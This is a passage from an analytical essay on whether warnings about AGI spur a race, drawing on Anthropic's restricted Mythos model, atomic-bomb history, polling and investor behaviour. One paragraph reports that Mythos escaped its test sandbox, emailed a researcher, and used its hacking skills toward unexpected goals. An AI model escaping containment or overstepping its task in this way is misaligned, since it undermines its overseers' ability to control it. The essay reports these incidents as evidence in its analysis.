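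In the Mythos case, the restriction gave defenders a head start. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, so many that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also used the time to work on safeguards. In October, it opened a wider programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models.

Restricting Mythos was only ever likely to provide a head start. Just Security expected other American companies to develop similar abilities, and noted that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. At least one group of outsiders got into Mythos without permission, reportedly on the day of the launch. Some software developers thought the restriction was a mistake and that everyone would be safer if every defender could use the model.

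The approach also suits hacking unusually well, because the model that finds a software flaw can help fix it. An AI that helped design a pathogen might also help develop a vaccine, but vaccinating a country takes longer than updating a company's software.

Restricting access also means choosing who gets the advantage. A private company mostly chose who got access to Mythos, and then the White House tried to influence the list. European governments complained that they had been left out. Nolan quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab on how much everybody depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

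Measures against misuse can make a seizure of power easier. They restrict dangerous tools to trusted organisations, and a small group that wanted to take over would probably be part of one. Anthropic evidently saw the danger, since it refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a would-be dictator would also want. The contract it was negotiating with the NSA reportedly barred the agency from using the model to process Americans' data, which would limit one kind of abuse if the agency complied.

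### Whom a warning about loss of control deters

A government can respond to a misuse warning by keeping the technology away from everyone else, but this wouldn't prevent loss of control, because the system would be dangerous even if only the government had it. Warning about loss of control is therefore a better way to discourage a race, but only if the listener believes the warning.

Someone who rejects a loss-of-control warning entirely, including its claim that AGI would be powerful, has no new reason to race. The warning can encourage racing among people who believe that AGI would be enormously powerful but assume their own engineers could control it. For them, it is in effect a misuse warning about a tool far more valuable than Mythos, and a misuse warning can tempt even someone who understands and accepts all of it.

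The Mythos launch also included some evidence about loss of control. The Next Web reports that in one demonstration, the model escaped its restricted test environment and emailed one of the researchers testing it. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes used its hacking skills to pursue another goal in ways the company did not expect. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that anyone who deploys such an agent against an enemy starts a process whose course "they cannot fully predict".

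None of this seems to have deterred the agencies, and their decision may have been reasonable. A model that occasionally does something unexpected is a long way from one that could overthrow a government, and an intelligence agency can run it on a closed network with people watching. But as models improve, officials will face the same choice with more to gain and more to lose, and a model's everyday usefulness will probably impress them more than an odd incident in a test.

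A warning may also need to convince nearly everyone who could build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when several groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the one least worried about the risk may decide the outcome. Suppose five governments could build AGI and each has an independent 80% chance of accepting that nobody could control it. The chance that all five accept this is about 33%, compared with 64% if there were only two governments. Persuading most of them would still help, since fewer would pursue AGI and more would be willing to put pressure on the rest.

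Warnings about misuse can do some good with less agreement than warnings about loss of control need. If one company restricts a model because it fears hackers, its partners can repair their software even if its competitors carry on as before. But a government could adopt every safeguard against hackers and terrorists and then, believing it had acted responsibly, build a system it couldn't control.

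## Earlier warnings that led their hearers to build

In 1939 and 1940, physicists who had fled Nazi rule warned the American and British governments that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the two countries later built one together. The physicists' letters are an imperfect precedent for the worry about AGI warnings, because they were meant to start a programme, whereas most people who warn about AGI want the opposite. A closer parallel would be a case where someone learned something from a warning that its author never meant to teach. There are fewer such cases, and there is less evidence about them.

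### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, told the president that physicists could almost certainly set off a nuclear chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the near future. He thought it conceivable, though "much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and find money for experiments. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work.

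Roosevelt understood Einstein's letter as a warning about a German bomb, though Einstein never wrote that Germany was building one. According to the Nuclear Museum, he told Alexander Sachs, the adviser who brought him the letter, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." He soon set up an advisory committee on uranium.

The museum calls the letter vital, but the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without it. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) points out that Roosevelt already knew about nuclear fission and that the committee mainly produced reports. By early 1941, it had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace (2014) asked him about the letter for MIRI's study of early attempts to prevent predicted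 disasters. He told her that another part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would probably have set up a similar committee anyway. He admits that his interpretation is stronger than most historians'.

In Wellerstein's account, the real push came from Britain. In 1941, the British government's MAUD committee concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. It sent them a report, but the chairman of the American committee didn't pass it on. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually crossed the Atlantic to find out what had happened, and persuaded Vannevar Bush and other important science administrators that the British were right. Bush took over the uranium work and sped it up, and by late 1942 it had become the Manhattan Project. Without this intervention, he thinks, the United States probably wouldn't have had a bomb ready by the summer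 of 1945.

A warning that a bomb might be possible led to a committee. The project to build one, which cost $2 billion, resulted from a British report's estimate that it was practical. In the earlier model of one government's choice, that report mainly raised q, the chance of success. Someone who warns that AGI is a few years away and explains what is still missing may therefore encourage a race more than someone who only says how terrible AGI would be.

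### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Britain's MAUD Committee was set up largely because of two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. According to the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry for *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, all the histories of the period recognise the memorandum's role in setting up the committee and, later, the British and American bomb projects.

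The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* estimated that a bomb made from a rare form of uranium would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. It also estimated that about a pound of the material would be enough for an explosion. The real amount is many times larger, so the mistake made the bomb look considerably easier to build than it was.

They called the weapon "practically irresistible", but their argument for building it didn't depend on wanting to use it. They suspected that it would be unsuitable for Britain, because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians. Instead, they argued from what Germany might do:

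1. All the relevant theory was in published papers, so German scientists could easily have had the same idea. Frisch and Peierls had no information that they had.
2. A German plant for separating the uranium could be too small to attract attention.
3. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another.
4. Separating enough uranium would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb.

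Frisch and Peierls concluded that Britain should start producing a bomb as soon as possible. They expected a British bomb to deter a German one, which would make d in the model negative, so the worse the catastrophe, the stronger their case for building. The argument is good if its premises are right, even for a reader who thinks a nuclear war would be horrifying. The same reasoning would apply to an AGI that obeyed a hostile government, if having one's own AGI could deter an attack. It wouldn't apply to loss of control, since a misaligned AI in one country isn't a reason to create another.

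The two physicists also saw the danger of publicising their idea. They asked the government to keep the report secret because even a rumour linking uranium separation to a bomb might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". Unlike most people who warn about AGI, they could make their case to the British government without alerting the German one. Secrecy did not keep the work from the Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained a MAUD report by October 1941.

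Britain might have gone ahead without the memorandum. Frisch and Peierls thought others could work out the idea from published papers, and the history of fission suggests they were right. Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept their discovery of fission secret, Americans would have made it within a few weeks. The memorandum may therefore have saved the Allies months or a year or two, which was still enough to decide whether anyone used the bomb in a war that ended in August 1945.

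### What silence told the Soviet Union

Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked with Einstein on the letter, had first tried to keep the danger quiet by asking other scientists in 1939 not to publish on chain reactions. Those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France published his finding that each splitting uranium atom released about 3.5 neutrons on average, and commented that a chain reaction seemed possible. A week later, German scientists met to set up a committee on fission known as the Uranium Club, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. To ask physicists not to discuss a bomb, Szilard also had to tell them that one might be possible, and Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign primed those he contacted to think about weapons.

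Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was trying to restart his country's nuclear research after the German invasion had stopped it. His colleagues and government officials weren't interested. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, according to a review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work in the Soviet Union.

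This illustrates Bostrom's point that hiding an idea can reveal its value, but it is much less clear that the letter changed anything. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says that nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history published by the institute where Flyorov had worked, report that the fate of his original letters to the government is unknown. One did reach Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science on the wartime State Defence Committee, but he already knew about fission because he had visited the Berlin laboratory that discovered it. The government took its first decisions in May 1942, but serious work began only in the spring of 1943.

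Soviet leaders also had better evidence than missing papers. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), a spy in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and the MAUD report followed. Soviet researchers had first learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far American and German work had advanced. According to the Wilson Center, both Stalin's scientists and his spies prodded him into starting a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943.

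In February 1941, Viktor Maslov had already made a last, unsuccessful attempt to persuade the Soviet leadership to start a military nuclear programme, an idea that leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticised. He wrote his appeal, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), before Soviet spies had obtained the MAUD report. The comparison is rough, since the German invasion also came between the two letters, but it suggests that evidence of a rival's programme mattered more than another scientist's opinion that a bomb was possible.

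Even that evidence didn't produce an all-out effort. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British documents might be disinformation, and shortages of uranium and equipment slowed the programme. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin immediately authorised a crash programme and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that he could have anything he asked for. Like the American agencies that wanted Mythos, Stalin was persuaded more by seeing the technology work than by reading about it.

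Fear of a rival later helped bring about the hydrogen bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed developing it. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the bomb's supporters won by arguing that the Soviet Union might be ahead. The Americans had no information at the time about any Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. There was one, but intelligence about American research had triggered it, and President Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead made the Soviets hurry.

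Some scientists had warned about this. In September 1945, Vannevar Bush wrote to Truman that one path led to a secret arms race and the other to international collaboration. His warning fit Karnofsky's caution frame, and at first many people agreed with it, including military men. But someone who already distrusts a rival can interpret even a proposal to stop the race as an attempt to win it. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, Stalin suspected a trick to preserve the American monopoly.

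### The al-Qaeda memo

The case that best fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard is a captured al-Qaeda memo from the late 1990s, usually attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. According to its author, al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Those enemies weren't trying to encourage al-Qaeda, which hadn't been thinking about such weapons, but their concern convinced it that the weapons must be worth having.

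The memo is still only one person's explanation of how the group became interested. Its author had a reason to emphasise the enemy's fear if he wanted colleagues to support the project. Al-Qaeda could also have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from news of Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo.

Al-Qaeda made very little progress with the idea and never carried out a biological attack. A terrorist group can learn from a warning where to look, but it still needs a dangerous strain, a laboratory and people who know how to use both. That offers some reassurance about terrorists but less about AGI, because the governments and companies that hear warnings about AGI already have engineers and money. Deciding that AGI is worth pursuing may therefore be a much larger part of the work for them than choosing a weapon is for terrorists.

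### People who feared AGI and built laboratories

The three laboratories that did the most to start the present race each had founders who took the risk from AGI seriously. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher and historian Émile Torres wrote that nobody had done more to speed up the race than the people warning about AGI, and thought it plausible that there would have been no race without them.

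DeepMind is the best example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now perhaps the best-known advocate of shutting down AGI research, cofounded an annual conference called the Singularity Summit in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, shortly before they cofounded DeepMind. Afterwards Hassabis approached Peter Thiel, another of the conference's founders, who gave them $1.85 million to get started. A year later, Legg described AGI as his "number 1 risk for this century".

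Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The same year, he cofounded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and cofounded Anthropic in 2021, had said in an interview that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded Tallinn that AGI was dangerous.

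Altman has supported part of the charge. In 2023, he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". (Salon lightly edited the post.) He added that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres admits that Altman was partly trolling, and Altman isn't an impartial judge of Yudkowsky's influence, since Yudkowsky wants to shut down his company. But Altman was in a good position to know why OpenAI started.

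He credits Yudkowsky with making people interested in AGI, not with frightening them. Yudkowsky's early efforts promoted AGI as well as warning about it. In 2001 Yudkowsky created a mailing list, to which Legg contributed, whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and the Singularity Summit covered the promise of AGI along with its dangers. Legg and Hassabis may have been drawn by that promise without having to infer it from a warning. DeepMind got an investor from the conference, but a purely optimistic event could also have supplied one.

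The founders had also heard explicit advice not to build. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. This is only their account. If it is accurate, then unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story, the founders understood the danger when they went ahead.

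Torres's explanation is that many people in this circle believed someone would eventually build AGI, so it might as well be them, since they would do it more safely. This is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

The usual reply to Torres is that scientific and commercial progress would have attracted the money anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google's business depends on text and search, so the company could see why software that understands language would be useful without hearing it from Yudkowsky. By 2024, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $4 billion into Anthropic. The products can easily explain investments of that size.

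The reply is less convincing for the years around 2010, when the sums were small and, as Altman pointed out, most people considered AGI far from respectable. A few million dollars and a handful of believers could make a real difference then. Most likely, the people who worried about AGI brought the race forward by some years and strongly influenced who took part, but a race of some kind would have happened without them. Nobody knows how many years earlier it started because of them, but those years could matter a great deal if alignment research needs the time.

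### What the hearers already believed

Nearly all the people who responded to a warning by building already feared a rival. Roosevelt thought of the Nazis as soon as Sachs raised the subject, Flyorov took missing papers as proof of a foreign bomb project, and Truman approved the hydrogen bomb amid fears of a Soviet lead. The founders of AI laboratories worried about who would build AGI if they didn't. Al-Qaeda fits less well, because it had enemies but wasn't racing anyone to the weapon.

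The builders also thought they could control what they built. Frisch and Peierls explained in a few sentences that a piece of uranium below the critical size is perfectly safe, so the bomb's makers could keep the parts a few inches apart until they wanted an explosion. The AI founders had nothing comparable, but they evidently thought the odds were good enough. Amodei, for instance, said in the same interview that people should take the destruction of humanity seriously "at the very least as a tail risk", which suggests he thought it might well be unlikely.

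A clear warning about the bomb's power wasn't enough by itself to get one built. In 1939 the German chemist Paul Harteck told the military authorities in Berlin that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage", yet the German programme got little government support and never came close to producing a bomb.

The Allies' fear of the German bomb programme was mistaken. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. Better information about Germany might have kept him from writing, but it didn't stop the project once it was under way. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

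## What the general public hears

Very few people could build AGI themselves, but voters can push a government towards a race or away from one. If warnings mainly make AGI look valuable, voters would probably want their own country to get it first, but if warnings mainly frighten them, they would probably want their governments to slow down.

### Whether people take in the danger

Unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story, most Americans recognize the danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

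Many also want AI to slow down. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

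The heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown that month, but their warnings may not have changed many minds about the pace. In February, 63% of Americans had already told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The two polls aren't perfectly comparable, partly because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

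Years of warnings also seem to have affected some groups much more than others. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The figure has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and could have heard the same warnings, so the difference probably has a lot to do with whom they trust.

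Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else people hear about AI, which polls can't do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans but including 1,500 people from Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

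The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average answer rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but that rise could easily have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines seemed to think immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this effect didn't appear in the larger third experiment. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. *Anthropomorphism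 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, points out that institutions might change what they fund and regulate even if individuals aren't distracted.

A headline can therefore increase people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but this doesn't show whether they also come to see AGI as worth having. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment came closer to measuring that by asking how powerful people thought AI was, but their article reports results only for AI's capability to cause various outcomes and the likelihood and impact of those outcomes. Participants also answered soon after reading a few lines, so the reported effects may not last.

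A longer explanation can shift people's views further, at least among those who choose to attend. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

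The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

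Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The audience was unusual, since only 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement in 2023. There was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Still, the event suggests that newcomers can understand the danger of AGI as well as its power if someone spends an hour explaining it. But the survey didn't ask whether anyone should build AGI, or who should, and someone could agree that the risk is a global priority and still want America to build it first.

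### Whether people who see danger want to hold back

The best evidence on attitudes to something like AGI is old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. 34% of respondents expected it to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 27% expected it to be good. 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it.

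People's answers to those two questions were strongly correlated (0.69, where 1 is a perfect match). The more harmful they expected the technology to be, the more they tended to oppose developing it. If many had reasoned that something so dangerous must be worth having, the relationship should have been weaker or even reversed. But the questions didn't mention a rival, and in 2018 few people had used anything like today's AI.

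*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including China, India and the United States, found more support for regulation among people who considered AI a high risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

Military AI is an exception. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They asked how appropriate it would be for armed forces to use AI in six ways, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Before collecting the data, they registered a prediction that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of these uses, but they found that those people were more supportive.

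On seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), after controlling for other attitudes, age, sex, education and country. The relationship is weak, since someone at the top of the risk scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. Each extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to see countries use military force) with 0.17 points more.

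Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is a security dilemma, in which people worry about AI because it is powerful, expect other countries to use it, and conclude that their own armed forces need it too. This is almost exactly the reasoning by which an AGI warning would encourage a race. The second is that people who rate AI as risky may simply consider it important, and so be more open to its use in general.

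The survey can't show which explanation is right, but some of its results make the first less convincing. If fear of an enemy explained the link, the link should probably be strongest in places such as Taiwan and Finland, which face threats from powerful neighbours, but it was fairly similar across countries. Some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. That might help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had expected them to be less supportive.

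The 0.10 figure doesn't mean that a warning would increase support for military AI. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed each respondent once and showed no one a warning, so they couldn't observe anyone's views changing. The figure also compares people who see equal benefits in AI, whereas a frightening warning might make AI seem less beneficial. If the relationships were causal, a warning that raised perceived risk by one point and lowered perceived benefit by a quarter of a point would leave support almost unchanged.

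The survey also isn't about AGI. Only one of its four questions about risk mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The others were about unemployment, political manipulation and losing control over people's lives, so a person could score fairly high by worrying about jobs. Approving of software that recommends evacuation routes also doesn't imply support for a race to build a system that could overpower everyone.

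People did care about human control. In all nine countries, the least popular use was the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Still, Britain was the only country where its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of this use too.

### What changes when a rival is mentioned

Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment in their 2018 survey that bears more directly on racing. Everybody first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military uses. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The rest each read one of three additions, chosen at random:

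- **Nationalism** (505 people): American military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more to stay ahead. A leaked memo by a senior security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks** (493 people): Both countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, which could cause a catastrophe involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
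- **Common humanity** (492 people): The same passage about catastrophe, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking in place of Musk's. Hawking warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but says that with proper management it could do good.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

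| Addition | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Zhang and Dafoe found only one clear effect. The article about war risks reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, although the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points and the share who disagreed rose by six.

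The 27% is the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with "don't know" answers set to the overall average. The drop is roughly a sixth of the distance between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree", and is a large percentage only because the starting score was close to zero. From a starting score of 1.6, the same drop would have been about 10%.

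The effect might also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles on two statements, which makes six tests. If none of the articles had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

If the effect is real, the difference in content between Musk's warning and Hawking's may help explain it. Musk blames the competition for the danger, so a reader can infer that more military spending would add to it. Hawking says AI could be disastrous or wonderful depending on how people manage it, which a reader could take as a reason for careful people to build it. Musk's warning is about d in the earlier model of one government's choice, the added risk that deters racing, while Hawking's is mostly about p, which has little effect. Hawking's warning is also closer to a typical existential-risk warning, and it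 had no clear effect on support for investment or cooperation.

None of the articles clearly increased support for an arms race. Even the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which openly encouraged racing, didn't increase support for military investment. But every group had already read about Chinese spending, and the statement about investment mentioned falling behind China. The experiment can therefore show what a warning adds once people are thinking about a rival, but not the effect of mentioning the rival.

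Many people wanted to compete and cooperate at once. Answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. In the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. That seems low, since a correlation so close to zero suggests a share near the 48% or so of all respondents who favoured more investment, but either figure means that many people supported both. Reading the war-risks article made people slightly more likely to treat the two as alternatives, with a correlation of −0.12.

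It can make sense to want both investment in AGI and cooperation with other countries. A country might invest so that it has something to bargain with, or in case talks fail. But the other side will see the investment and may decide the offer to cooperate isn't sincere.

In 2026, Americans cared more about keeping AI under human control than about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's report on the AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed about human control but differed sharply over competition with other countries.

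President Trump has argued against slowing down AI development because China might gain an advantage. This argument evidently hasn't persuaded everyone in his party, since 54% of Republicans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. But the question was about the pace of AI in the United States and didn't mention what China would do. Someone who wants American companies to slow down might change their mind if told that Chinese companies wouldn't.

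Which rival matters may also depend on where people live. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Each additional point of distrust went with 0.04 or 0.05 points more support. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries studied, including Taiwan and the United States.

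### Whether the public hears a prize

Polls consistently show that the public mainly hears danger. People who expected the most harm from something like AGI tended to oppose building it. Many people also see an upside. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* described high hopes alongside growing worries, and CBS News found optimism about scientific advances.

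Those hopes are different from belief in the prize, which is an advantage over other people. A new cancer drug would help Americans even if a Chinese laboratory discovered it, so expecting one gives them little reason to insist on being first. None of these surveys included a question about whether the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage over others, so some people may believe it would without having had a chance to say so.

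Mentioning a rival seems to give people a second fear without removing the first. Nearly half of Zhang and Dafoe's control group wanted more military investment despite the risk of worsening an arms race, and a similar share wanted cooperation despite the harm to America's lead. A better test would show some people an existential-risk warning and others none, mention China to half of each group, then ask everyone whether their country should try to build AGI first.

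Until someone runs that test, politicians can find support in the polls for almost any policy except ignoring AI. A president could cite the 64% who say AI is developing too fast as a reason to slow down, or could choose to race and promise to stay ahead of China and keep AI under human control. Many voters would probably like both promises.

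## What investors hear

Investors fund much of the race to AGI. Although human extinction would kill them too, the chance of it has little effect on how much they think a share in an AI company is worth.

### Why a share price can leave out extinction

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. If humanity dies out, those profits are useless, but so is money in the bank. An investor choosing between the two can therefore consider only the futures in which people survive. If a warning convinces her that AI will be extremely powerful, those futures may look more profitable. She may then pay more for the share even though she thinks she is more likely to die.

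Suppose an investor considers only two outcomes over the next year, human survival and extinction. A warning persuades her that an AI company's technology is much more powerful than she had thought, and that extinction is ten times as likely. To keep the sums simple, assume she earns no interest, faces no other risks and finds a dollar equally useful whenever she spends it.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
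|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 10% |
| Value of the share in a year if humanity survives | $100 | $130 |
| Most she would pay if she would otherwise keep the money in the bank | $100 | $130 |
| Most she would pay if she would otherwise spend the money now | $99 | $117 |

If an investor keeps $130 in the bank, she has a 90% chance of being alive to use it. If she buys the share for $130, she has the same 90% chance of being alive to own something worth $130, so she would pay $130 whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. Catastrophe cancels out of Tan's model of the AGI race for much the same reason.

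She could also spend the money on a holiday before any extinction. Compared with the holiday, the share is worth 90% of $130, or $117, because it is worth nothing to her if humanity goes extinct. That is still $18 more than she would have paid before the warning. She would pay less than before only if she thought the share would be worth under $110 if people survive. Fund managers mostly choose between investments and can't spend their clients' money on themselves, so the comparison with the bank fits them better.

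Smaller disasters do affect the price, because money is still useful afterwards. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, its developer might go bankrupt while people with savings accounts kept their savings. Shareholders also lose if a warning leads governments or companies to slow down. Suppose the investor in the example expects a 50% chance of a slowdown, which would leave the share worth only $60. The share's average value if humanity survives falls to $95, so she pays less than before the warning, even though she now thinks AI is more powerful than she used to.

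The argument assumes that the investor cares only about her own money. Someone who worries about extinction might refuse to finance AGI, but buying a few shares makes almost no difference to whether it gets built. In the model of one government's choice, d is the risk added by joining the race, and for a small investor it is practically zero.

### Coxon's resignation and the charge of criti-hype

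On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked for OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

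Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Several critics thought the warning still worked as marketing.

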